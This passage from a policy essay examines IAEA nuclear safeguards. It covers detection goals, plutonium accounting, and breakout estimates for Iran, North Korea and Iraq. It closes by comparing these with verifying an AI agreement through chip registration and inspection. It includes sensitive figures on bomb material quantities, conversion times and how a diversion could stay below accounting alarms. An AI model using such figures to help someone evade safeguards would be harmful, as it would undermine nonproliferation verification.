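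Cochran is much more critical of the significant quantities, which he thinks are about eight times too high for plutonium and highly enriched uranium. His organization estimates that a country with little technical skill needs 6 kg of plutonium for a bomb about as powerful as those of 1945, and a highly skilled one needs 3 kg. The IAEA's 8 kg is close to what a beginner would need, especially allowing for processing losses, but it could be enough for a skilled weapons designer to make two bombs.

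### How the IAEA arrived at the goals

The objective of the standard safeguards agreement of 1972 is the "timely detection" of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material, and deterrence "by the risk of early detection". The agreement doesn't specify how much is significant or how soon is timely. The IAEA left that to a group of technical advisers, who submitted numbers in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections. The IAEA accepted the numbers as provisional guidelines, not as requirements.

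The principle was that the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time. For irradiated fuel and low-enriched uranium, the goal equals the longest conversion time in the IAEA's range. For unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the goal is a month, although the longest conversion time is three weeks. Cochran calls this puzzling. Cost may explain it, since matching a conversion time of seven days would mean visiting every store of such material at least once a week.

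Roberts writes in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that the IAEA doesn't have the resources to meet even the existing goals everywhere, and that they require work at hundreds of facilities where the risk is very low. Cochran writes that inspections are less frequent than the goals imply because of a shortage of resources and resistance from member countries. When the IAEA evaluated its own work in 2000, it gave more weight to whether a significant quantity had gone missing over the year than to whether inspectors would have noticed in time, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2017), an American research institute.

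### The warning test for each material

A timeliness goal is the longest detection delay the IAEA is prepared to accept. If conversion time is used in place of breakout time, subtracting the goal from it gives the warning other countries would have if the IAEA just met its goal. The next table also shows the warning if inspectors need only half the time allowed. It counts a month as 30 days.

| Form of material | Warning if detection takes the full time | Warning if it takes half the time |
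| --- | --- | --- |
| Metal | −23 to −20 days | −8 to −5 days |
| Unirradiated compounds and mixtures | −23 to −9 days | −8 to +6 days |
| Irradiated fuel | −2 to 0 months | −0.5 to +1.5 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | −9 to 0 months | −3 to +6 months |

If detection takes the full time the goals allow, it never comes before a government could have finished making its bomb parts. With plutonium metal, the government could have those parts about three weeks before anyone else knew that the metal was missing.

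These figures are somewhat too pessimistic for most countries, because few would have made and tested everything else in advance. Transport and assembly would also add some days. But the IAEA counts time only until its inspectors detect the diversion. More time passes while they rule out innocent explanations and the IAEA's board considers the case and perhaps reports it to the Security Council.

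More frequent inspections can't provide enough warning for metal. Suppose other countries need six months to agree on a response and make it effective, as in the first example of warning time. Even if inspectors noticed the diversion within an hour, the government would have its parts in ten days. Frequent inspections wouldn't be enough for unirradiated compounds or irradiated fuel either, because their conversion times are also well under six months. Six months' warning would be possible only for low-enriched or natural uranium, and only if conversion took longer than that and inspectors noticed the diversion quickly.

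For the other materials, warning has to come from a step before the diversion, such as building a secret workshop or accumulating the material. But a government may lawfully accumulate plutonium under safeguards.

### Why the IAEA's year is not the board's year

The IAEA's goal for low-enriched uranium is about as long as the board's year of warning, but the board meant the time left after an open seizure, while the IAEA means the longest that a diversion should go undetected. A government that converted its uranium into weapon parts in nine months and went undetected for twelve would have the parts three months before the diversion was detected, and the IAEA would still have met its goal.

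A warning period of more than a year would have made the 1946 plan safer, whereas a longer timeliness goal at the IAEA means a later alarm. A country would have an arsenal by the end of the board's year, but only the parts for one bomb by the end of the IAEA's.

If a government openly seized its own low-enriched uranium today, such as by expelling the inspectors, the seizure would be detected almost at once, so the timeliness goal would hardly matter. By the IAEA's figures, other countries would have 3 to 12 months before the uranium could be turned into a weapon. Cochran thinks the upper end is too long and that the work could take only weeks, depending on the size and type of the enrichment plant.

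Much of the difference from 1946 comes from the centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that has replaced the porous barriers of the diffusion plants. Cochran quotes an estimate by Marvin Miller, another safeguards specialist, that a diffusion plant typically needs months to reach full production after a change of product, while a centrifuge plant needs only hours. Centrifuges are also easier to hide. Miller estimated that a centrifuge plant able to make 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year would probably draw less than 100 kilowatts and cover about 500 square metres. Its electricity use would be hard to notice, although unexplained demand was one of the traces the board had in mind.

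### Counting plutonium at a large plant

Inspectors can count fuel assemblies one by one, so at an ordinary power reactor a missing one should show up as a plain discrepancy. A reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel, and the plutonium then moves through tanks and pipes as a liquid. Here inspectors have to rely on measurements, which they compare with the accounts:

> material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

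The result at such a plant is almost never exactly zero, even if nobody has taken anything, for much the same reasons that the UN Atomic Energy Commission gave in 1946.

Cochran estimates that the unexplained difference at a reprocessing plant is between 0.5 and 1 per cent of the plutonium that passes through it. Used fuel from an ordinary power reactor contains about 1 per cent plutonium, so a pilot plant that processes 80 tonnes of fuel a year handles some 800 kg of plutonium. The difference is then 4 to 8 kg a year, or half to one significant quantity. At some commercial plants, which are ten times as large, it is 40 to 80 kg a year. Cochran concludes that a government with such a plant could take a significant quantity in about a month without detection. That assumes a difference of 1 per cent. At 0.5 per cent, it would take more than two months.

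The IAEA's own standard for a plutonium reprocessing plant is an uncertainty of 1 per cent, expressed as a standard deviation, a measure of the typical size of the error. For the large plant, that is 80 kg over a year. In 2001 the IAEA generally accepted a false alarm in at most 5 per cent of cases, and it called a 90 per cent chance of detection "high". If the errors follow the usual bell curve, these figures imply the following:

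- The accounts would raise an alarm only if more than about 130 kg of plutonium seemed to be missing.
- A government would have to take about 234 kg, or 29 significant quantities, before the chance of an alarm reached 90 per cent.
- If it took one significant quantity, the chance of an alarm would be about 6 per cent, hardly more than the 5 per cent for an honest plant.

An alarm would therefore be very weak evidence of a small diversion. If other governments had put the chance of one at 5 per cent, an alarm would raise their estimate to about 6 per cent.

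The 1 per cent standard dates from the 1970s, and newer instruments may do better, but halving the uncertainty would raise the chance of detecting the loss of a single significant quantity only from 6 to about 7 per cent. Taking stock every month instead of every year would help much more. If the error shrank in proportion to the amount processed, the chance of detecting 8 kg taken within one month would be about a third. But the operator would have to take stock twelve times a year, and a patient government could spread the theft over many months.

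For this reason the IAEA supplements the accounts with seals, cameras and radiation monitors, and its inspectors may be present continuously at plants with large amounts of plutonium. A government that wanted to take 8 kg would have to get the plutonium out past these checks as well as hide the loss in the accounts.

### Judging the country as a whole

In the early 1990s, the discovery of undeclared nuclear work in some countries showed that watching declared plants was not enough. The IAEA began to look at each country's nuclear activities as a whole, and in 1997 its board approved the model for the additional protocol. Inspectors can now ask to visit many places on 24 hours' notice, or on two hours' notice at a site they are already inspecting. The 1946 report had suggested going to the International Court.

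The older rules set the same inspection frequency for the same kind of plant everywhere, on the assumption that any country might have a hidden workshop. Under the IAEA's State-level concept, staff list the routes a particular country could take to get material for a bomb. One route might be to divert used fuel, reprocess it secretly at a declared plant and turn the plutonium into metal at a hidden site. The staff then decide how likely they want to be to detect each step, and how quickly.

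This has made the timeliness goals less uniform. The goals had not changed in the fifteen years after Miller's critical 1990 study, but they were "no longer universally applied", as Lyman notes in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded against Diversion*. The IAEA may allow itself more time to detect diversion in a country where it has found no sign of diversion or undeclared activities and has concluded that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use. In 2024 it reached this conclusion for 75 of the 137 countries that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Routine inspections of an ordinary power reactor can drop from four a year to one, according to slides from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025).

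The IAEA has also changed its definition of "detection time". In 2001 it was the longest time that might pass between a diversion and its detection. In the 2022 glossary it is an estimate of the time available to detect a step, for example from the diversion until the end of the route. This is much closer to breakout time than the earlier definition was.

Longer goals make sense if the country has no hidden reprocessing plant, because it would have to build one first. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge study that estimated a small, crude plant could start operating four to six months after construction began and produce its first 10 kg of plutonium about a week later. But the government could leave its used fuel in place until the plant was ready. The accounts would then stay in order during the months when a warning would be most useful, and any warning would depend on somebody noticing the construction.

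### The timely-warning criticism

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter made an early and influential case against this system in "Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules" (*Foreign Policy*, winter 1976–77), which Krepon (2009), in *Albert Wohlstetter on Proliferation*, calls prescient. Wohlstetter worried that a country could lawfully separate plutonium for its power programme and come within a short time of a bomb. It would break its promise only at the very end, when even perfect inspection would detect the violation too late.

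Gilinsky and Sokolski, in *Is the IAEA's Safeguards Strategic Plan Sufficient?*, want the IAEA to distinguish between monitoring, which may reveal a diversion only after it has happened, and safeguarding, which reveals it early enough for others to prevent a bomb. They argue that the IAEA would then have to admit that it cannot safeguard reprocessing and enrichment plants, although it should keep inspecting them. The slides from Nuclear Policy 101 include the conclusion of the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, which Sokolski heads, on plutonium and highly enriched uranium in metal form: "Timely detection is not possible."

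The IAEA replies that safeguards deter cheating because a government considering it has to take into account the risk of early detection. It admits that absolute assurance is impossible and that the strength of the deterrent is "essentially non-quantifiable".

Unpredictable inspections could detect missing plutonium before it has been made into bomb parts. Suppose inspectors visit a store of plutonium metal on the first of every month and always notice if any is missing. A government that takes the metal on the second will have bomb parts by the twelfth at the latest, with no risk of an earlier visit. If the inspectors come at random, still once a month on average, there is a 21 per cent chance that they arrive within seven days of the theft and a 28 per cent chance within ten. The IAEA uses unannounced or short-notice visits at some fuel factories and centrifuge plants.

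A chance of 21 to 28 per cent is too low for anyone who needs certain warning, but it may deter a cautious government. Late detection can also deter, because other countries can still impose an embargo after the first bomb exists, though they may be more reluctant by then.

Defenders also point to what the IAEA has added to safeguards since 1991. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) argue that these changes made safeguards much more effective, and Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, describe the system as vital to confidence in the treaty. Carlson has spent much of his career in safeguards, so neither is an outsider's assessment. But the critics' evidence supports them on one method. Inspectors wipe surfaces in an enrichment plant and analyse the dust for particles of highly enriched uranium, which are very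 hard to keep from escaping. This would not reveal a plant that nobody had sampled, but Miller, in the passage that Cochran quotes, says it dramatically improved confidence that the IAEA could detect production of highly enriched uranium at a declared plant.

Some supporters of safeguards dislike the timeliness goals for a different reason. They think some of the IAEA's detection goals are unattainable and that using them weakens confidence in safeguards generally, according to the political scientist Lawrence Scheinman in a passage reproduced by Acamedia. Miller thought it reasonable to judge the system by its goals. If the IAEA dropped them, it would no longer fall short of its own goals, but other countries wouldn't gain any time to respond.

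Cochran proposes instead that countries without nuclear weapons should not have reprocessing plants of pilot size or larger, enrichment plants, or a significant quantity of unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Like the board's rule, this one restricts activities, and it would restore much of what the board wanted. But it would leave countries that already have nuclear weapons free to run these plants, whereas the board's rule would have applied to the United States too. Countries without nuclear weapons could object that Article IV promises them peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination".

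## What do Iran, North Korea and Iraq show about warning and response?

The 1946 plan relied on clear signals and a long warning to give other governments time to stop a violator. Three later cases offer a rough test of that idea. North Korea expelled international inspectors and tested a bomb less than four years later. Iraq hid most of its programme until after it lost a war. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants although nobody had publicly shown that Iran was building a weapon.

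### What the estimates for Iran count

News reports often say Iran is a few weeks or months from "breakout". According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020), breakout time usually means the time needed to produce enough material for one bomb, typically 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. It doesn't include the time needed to turn the enriched gas into metal, build the rest of the device and fit it to a missile. A government can hide those later steps more easily than enrichment.

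More centrifuges, better centrifuges or a stock of partly enriched uranium all shorten the time needed to produce weapons-grade uranium, which is enriched to around 90 per cent. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 20 per cent enrichment there are only four, so most of the separation has already been done. The Arms Control Association estimates that reaching 20 per cent takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade. If a set of centrifuges needed ten months to enrich natural uranium to weapons grade, it would need about one month starting from a sufficient stock at 20 per cent.

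Analysts also have to guess how quickly Iran could rearrange its centrifuges, how many would break and how much uranium would be wasted, and they often assume the worst case. In the next table, the figures up to 2020 come from the Arms Control Association, and the later estimates come from the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for the U.S. Congress.

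| When | Time to material for one bomb | What Iran had |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the interim deal of 2013 | 2–3 months | About 200 kg of gas at 20 per cent and more than 10,000 working centrifuges |
| Under the 2015 agreement | About 12 months | At most 300 kg of gas at 3.67 per cent and 5,060 centrifuges enriching |
| June 2020 | 3–6 months | 1,088 kg at 2–4.5 per cent and some advanced centrifuges |
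| March 2022 | As little as a week | A growing stock at up to 60 per cent |
| May 2025 | Probably less than a week | Over 400 kg at up to 60 per cent |

Official figures did not always match. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told lawmakers that Iran would need about 12 days, according to The Jerusalem Post. The difference between 7 days and 12 hardly matters for most responses, since both are far too short for an embargo.

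### What the 2015 agreement bought

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, and they lifted sanctions in return. The negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough material for a bomb. Jon Wolfsthal, who had worked on the issue in the White House, later wrote that the year was meant to leave time "to generate an international response". A State Department official gave the Congressional Research Service another reason for the figure, which was that it had been useful for selling the deal politically.

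The board's year in 1946 was the time a country would need to build an arsenal, while the Iran agreement's year was the time Iran would need to get the material for a single bomb. Going from that material to dozens of bombs would have taken Iran much longer.

The agreement probably did little to lengthen the time to a finished first weapon. American intelligence agencies thought in 2015 that everything except the material would take Iran about a year, and that Iran could do this work while it was enriching. The total is then whichever of the two takes longer:

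> time to a first weapon = the longer of (time for the material, time for everything else)

Before the interim deal, one part took 2–3 months and the other took 12 months. The total was the longer of the two, which was a year. Under the agreement, both parts took about 12 months, so the total was still a year.

The agreement lengthened the part of a bomb effort that inspectors could see. Without it, Iran could have worked on the weapon in secret for nine or ten months and used its declared uranium only in the last two or three. Under the agreement, Iran would have had to begin enriching for a bomb about a year before it had one, in plants under close inspection. On these estimates, the warning from declared plants rose from two or three months to nearly a year, even though the total time needed to build a bomb was no longer.

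The year in the headlines applied only if Iran used its declared plants. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program* says inspectors would almost certainly detect such an attempt, so Iran would probably use secret plants instead. To make a secret plant harder to equip and supply, the agreement had the IAEA monitor Iran's production of centrifuges and uranium ore concentrate. This is fairly close to the board's idea of starting control at the mine.

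### From a year to a week

The United States left the agreement in May 2018, while Iran was still keeping to it. From 2019 Iran exceeded its limits step by step, telling the IAEA beforehand, and inspectors reported what Iran did.

Governments could therefore see the signal, but they could not agree on what it meant. Enrichment is lawful under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Arms Control Association, which supported the agreement, argued in 2020 that Iran was using reversible steps to put pressure on the other parties over sanctions. That reading was reasonable when Iran was enriching to 4.5 per cent, but it became harder to defend when Iran went to 60 per cent. No other treaty member without nuclear weapons has produced such material, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

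Meanwhile, inspectors saw less. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the additional protocol and stopped giving early notice of new plants. In June 2022 it removed the cameras and other equipment that the IAEA had installed under the agreement. The IAEA (2025) said it could never restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges and rotors Iran had made, or of its stock of ore concentrate. The breakout time at declared plants had fallen from a year to about a week, and a secret plant would probably have taken longer to detect than before.

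Yet Iran stayed about that close for more than three years, from March 2022 to June 2025, and there is no public evidence that it made weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. A breakout estimate measures a government's capability and is a poor guide to whether or when the government will use that capability.

By 13 June 2025 Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, containing at most about 265 kg of uranium-235. At the IAEA's 25 kg per bomb, that is enough for ten bombs after further enrichment, which is also the figure the IAEA gives.

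### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because Iran had failed for years to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. Murphy (2026) reports in *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* that in twelve days the two countries destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating.

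Both governments argued that Iran was getting too close to a weapon. The IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme, and American intelligence agencies publicly assessed in 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon. Both governments therefore used force without the kind of danger signal the board had in mind.

Iran's short breakout time may help to explain this. If a country needs less than a week to make the material for a bomb, even daily inspections can give only a few days' warning. A government that expects so little warning has a motive to attack before it sees a violation, much as a country with only two vulnerable plants has a motive to arm at the first rumour. The Arms Control Association warned in 2020 that too much attention to breakout could be used to justify a military strike. But Iran's breakout time had been about a week since 2022, so it cannot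 explain why the attack came in June 2025. Political judgement and military opportunity must have mattered too.

An earlier response had been much slower. When the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, the Council told Iran to halt some of its work and then passed several sanctions resolutions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The agreement came nine years after the referral. Sanctions may well have helped to bring it about, but that response was useful only because Iran was not racing to build a bomb in that time.

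### After the strikes

The bombing set back the programme and also ended most of the inspections:

- **June 2025:** The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month.
- **2 July 2025:** Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.
- **9 September 2025:** Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections. Iran declared the agreement dead on 20 November.
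- **6 February 2026:** The IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan, where Iran had stored enriched uranium.
- **28 February 2026:** The United States and Israel attacked Iran again, including some nuclear sites.
- **9 September 2026:** The IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council.
- **13 November 2026:** The IAEA reported that it still could not verify where the uranium was or what state it was in.

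Before June 2025, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months. After the strikes, they raised the estimate to nine months to a year, and it was unchanged in May 2026, according to unnamed sources in Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026) traces the same figures to a Reuters report, so the two articles do not independently confirm each other. These estimates are for a finished bomb, so they cannot be compared directly with the "less than one week" estimate for material.

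If the estimates are right, the strikes added somewhere between three and nine months. But the detection delay may have grown by more. Inspectors had been visiting Iranian sites almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Material of this kind should normally get a check every month, as the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) notes, and by November 2026 nobody from the IAEA had checked it for about 17 months. If only inspectors could detect a dash for the bomb, and Iran had started one just after the strikes, the calculation would be:

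> warning time = 9 to 12 months − 17 months = −8 to −5 months

That is a worst case, because intelligence agencies and satellites are also watching. The US director of national intelligence testified in March 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment. In October the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). Satellites are much better at spotting a large plant being rebuilt than at finding a few hundred kilograms of uranium. The IAEA believes more than 200 kg is still at one site but cannot confirm it.

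Iran had also declared a fourth enrichment plant, in Isfahan, which no inspector has visited. The IAEA does not know exactly where it is, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). Iran says this plant was attacked too, but nobody has been able to check.

In the consultants' story of Ruritania, other countries' planes attack the seized plant first, and the story more or less ends there. After the strikes on Iran, the attackers still needed somebody to find out what had survived. Iran now argues that it cannot safely admit inspectors while under threat, a position its nuclear chief repeated in late November, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Even if this is partly a pretext, a government that expects more bombing has a reason to keep the location of its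 uranium secret.

The diplomatic response was also slow. Nearly 15 months passed between the finding of non-compliance and the referral to the Security Council, longer than the year of warning that the 2015 agreement was meant to provide. The war accounts for some of the delay. A strong response from the Council is unlikely anyway, because Russia and China, which can veto such a response, voted against the referral. Baruch and Gromyko argued over this use of the veto.

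### North Korea's open exit

North Korea gave the clearest signal of the three. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, and IAEA inspectors stayed there to monitor the freeze. In October 2002 American officials accused it of secretly enriching uranium, and the United States and its partners then stopped supplying fuel oil under the deal. In December North Korea broke the IAEA's seals, disabled its cameras and ordered the inspectors out, and the last of them left on 31 December.

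On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed it had served all but one day of that period in 1993, before suspending an earlier withdrawal. Other governments disputed this. Even three months would have been little warning, because North Korea already had the plants and the fuel.

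North Korea had about 8,000 used fuel rods in storage, containing roughly 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, or three or four of the IAEA's significant quantities. Published American estimates suggested that extracting it would take some months. American intelligence also thought that North Korea might already have one or two bombs made from plutonium it had separated before 1992. If so, the warning came about ten years too late to prevent the first bomb, but still in time to prevent the next few.

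The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003. The Council discussed the matter in April but imposed no penalties, which China, North Korea's main trading partner, opposed. Six countries, including North Korea, began talks that August, and in September 2005 North Korea promised to give up nuclear weapons. It did not keep the promise, and it tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Council imposed sanctions over the test. Until then it had restricted only missile-related trade, which it did after North Korea launched missiles that July.

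Forty-five months passed between the inspectors' departure and the test, almost four times the board's year. Other countries may have had much less time than that to prevent a bomb, because North Korea may have had a usable one long before it tested one. It said in 2003 that it had finished reprocessing the rods, and in February 2005 that it had nuclear weapons.

Still, the signal was about as clear as the board could have wished. North Korea had expelled international staff from a dangerous plant and announced that it was leaving the treaty, so nobody had to argue about missing grams of plutonium. But detection alone does not make a violator lose anything, as Iklé had pointed out in 1961. A war would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery, and the United States was already preparing to invade Iraq.

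North Korea's neighbours did not build nuclear weapons in response either. Japan had separated plutonium and South Korea had a large nuclear power industry, but both chose to rely on their alliances with the United States. A strategic balance of plants would have given them a means to respond, but they might not have used it.

North Korea's earlier signal had brought better results. After it announced its first withdrawal in 1993, the United States negotiated while preparing options for a strike on Yongbyon, and the 1994 freeze stopped plutonium production there for eight years. That was much longer than the board's year of warning, but the freeze left the used fuel in the country, and North Korea could resume production when the deal broke down.

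### What Iraq managed to hide

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors visited its declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They went in November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and correctly found all the declared material in place. But Iraq had spent years working secretly on enrichment and on a weapon, both in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at other sites.

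Inspectors learned the size of this programme only after the Gulf War. In April 1991 the Security Council required Iraq to declare all its nuclear material and to accept inspectors with far wider powers than usual. Iraq at first denied having a weapons programme. In June inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a military site, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the enrichment work in July, and the IAEA's board found it in non-compliance that month.

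After invading Kuwait, Iraq had also begun a crash plan to take the uranium out of its inspected reactor fuel and make one bomb within months. Bombing interrupted the work. The IAEA learned of the plan in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law fled abroad. Inspections were about six months apart, so a diversion just after a visit could have gone unnoticed until it was too late.

Barnard and colleagues had written that a whole programme "should be impossible to hide". Iraq hid large parts of one, including the work of several thousand people, from inspectors and largely from foreign intelligence. One of its enrichment methods was electromagnetic separation, which the Americans had used at Oak Ridge during the war and then given up, and few foreign analysts expected anyone to revive it. Groves turned out to be right when he said in 1946 that a country could conceal any one of the Oak Ridge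 methods. The board had worried that inspectors would overlook a factory because they did not know the principle it used, but analysts overlooked Iraq's even though its principle was already described in published histories.

However, Iraq only partly tests the board's claim. Ordinary safeguards did not cover mining, and inspectors went only where Iraq had declared nuclear material. Under the 1946 plan, Iraq would also have had to hide its purchases abroad and the extraction of uranium from its own phosphate, while geologists surveyed the country. The Authority would have had more chances to catch Iraq, though nobody can say how many would have worked.

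The board's claim also concerned a programme large enough to threaten a major war. After about ten years of secret work Iraq had no bomb, and later estimates mostly put its first one between one and three years away. The Iraqi case therefore strongly contradicts the claim for a programme aiming at one or a few bombs, but it is weaker evidence about a programme aiming at fifty.

There had been some signs that Iraq wanted nuclear weapons, but they did not show where its plants were. In March 1990, for example, British customs officers caught people smuggling parts to Iraq that could be used in nuclear weapons. When the air war began in January 1991, the American target list had only two nuclear sites on it, according to the US Air Force's later survey of the war. Inspectors eventually found more than twenty. The war stopped Iraq's nuclear programme, although the coalition had gone to war over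 Kuwait and knew too little about the programme to bomb most of it.

Twelve years later the American and British governments made the opposite mistake, saying that Iraq had revived its weapons programmes. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and that documents about uranium purchases from Niger were not authentic. The United States and its allies invaded later that month, partly because of the false claim, and found no active nuclear weapons programme. Less than three months before the invasion, North Korea had openly expelled IAEA inspectors.

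### How the cases compare

| Case | Signal and its clarity | Estimated time left | Response | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iran, 2019–2025 | Open breaches of the 2015 limits; their purpose was disputed | Fell from about 12 months to under a week, for one bomb's material | Sanctions and talks, then air strikes | Known enrichment plants wrecked, uranium unverified |
| North Korea, 2002–2006 | Inspectors expelled, treaty exit announced; very clear | Some months for several bombs' material; possibly one or two bombs already | Talks; sanctions over the test came after it | First test after 45 months |
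| Iraq, before 1991 | Scattered signs of smuggling; unclear | One to three years, by later estimates | No action against most of the hidden plants until the war over Kuwait | Inspectors dismantled the programme |
| Iraq, 2002–2003 | Claims of a revived programme; wrong | None to measure | Invasion | No active programme found |

In these cases a clearer signal did not bring a stronger response. North Korea gave the least ambiguous signal, and other governments responded mostly with talks, while the United States and its partners used force against Iran and Iraq on weaker evidence of a weapons programme. The harm governments expected from using force may explain their responses better. North Korea could do terrible damage to Seoul and might already have had a bomb, whereas Israel and the United States evidently thought they could withstand Iran's retaliation. But with so few cases, almost any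 explanation can be made to fit.

The cases are not independent either, since the invasion of Iraq took American attention and troops away from North Korea. They also leave out governments that considered building a bomb but decided against it because they expected a response. Those governments would be the best evidence that warning works, but they are hard to identify because a country that never starts a weapons program leaves nothing for inspectors to find.

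American presidents made political decisions to leave the Iran agreement, negotiate with North Korea and invade Iraq. Other presidents might have decided differently with the same estimates.

None of these countries faced an international monopoly. Each could lawfully have reactors, and Iran could lawfully enrich uranium. Other governments therefore spent years arguing about declarations, access and intent. A ban on national plants would have made some of that argument unnecessary. Under the board's plan, Iran's first enrichment plant would have been a violation on the day somebody found it, years before Iran had uranium enriched to 60 per cent. North Korea suggests that governments might have hesitated even then, but they would have had much more time to decide what to do.

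## Could an AI agreement have an equally clear danger signal?

The closest AI equivalent to a national uranium mine would be a large group of AI chips outside the sites that inspectors monitor. An agreement could make such a group a violation, whatever its owner was using it for. But the rule would work only once governments had registered nearly all the world's AI chips. Inspectors would still have to find out what the registered chips were being used for.

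### Why owning the chips proves little

To train an AI model, a developer runs huge amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. For the largest models, this takes thousands of specialised chips working together for months. Data centres house the chips and provide electricity, cooling and the fast connections the chips need to exchange their adjustments constantly.

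The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from an advisory board, describes computing power as one of the most promising things to check, because somebody has to make, ship and power the chips, whereas anyone can copy data or a program in seconds. The supply of AI chips, like that of uranium, is also narrow. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design the chips, and only a few factories can make them.

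But chips have far more lawful uses than uranium had in 1946. Once a developer has trained a model, the same chips can run it for customers. A company with 100,000 chips may be training a new model, answering millions of questions a day, or both, and it can switch by loading different software. The board had a similar problem with power reactors, which produce plutonium as well as power. But that plutonium stays in the fuel, where inspectors can look for it, whereas a training run may leave no trace on the chips.

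The board would probably have wanted an Authority to own all the chips. Recent proposals let owners keep their chips, subject to inspection. One is Plan A, a year-by-year scenario that Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, presents it as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and in 2035 they pause development for five years. According to the economist Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), each side declares its compute during the pause, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters.

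Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of superintelligence, have proposed a stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) would outlaw all research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

### Unregistered chips

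Under Plan A, the two countries would move almost all existing AI chips into licensed data centres, which each country would let the other inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by a writer who contributed to the plan, calls these "whitesites". A chip anywhere else would then be out of place, whatever it was being used for.

Inspectors would find either an unregistered chip or an empty slot where a registered chip should be. Chips are separate objects, so counting them is more like counting fuel assemblies than measuring plutonium in pipes.

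How soon they noticed would depend on the method. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, compare two:

- **Visits and cameras.** Inspectors count the chips in each data centre and install cameras. They could start immediately, and a removal would show up on camera or at the next count.
- **Chips that report their location.** Servers around the world send a chip a message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 km away. A missing reply could raise an alarm within hours.

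The second method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, because another device can then respond in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before anyone can rely on this method.

Many missing chips would have innocent explanations. Suppose a country registers a million chips, owners scrap 5 per cent of them each year, and the paperwork for one in fifty of those is lost. Then 1,000 chips would go unaccounted for every year without any cheating. Inspectors could account for most of these by making owners hand in their scrapped chips. Other chips would be missing because a smuggler had sold them to a company that wanted to avoid inspections. That would be a violation, but it would be as little evidence of the government's plans as a private company's illegal vanadium mine would have been in 1946.

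Chips sold before the agreement are a bigger problem, like ore that a government had dug up and hidden before the Authority took over. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and sellers' customer records would help governments find many of the rest.

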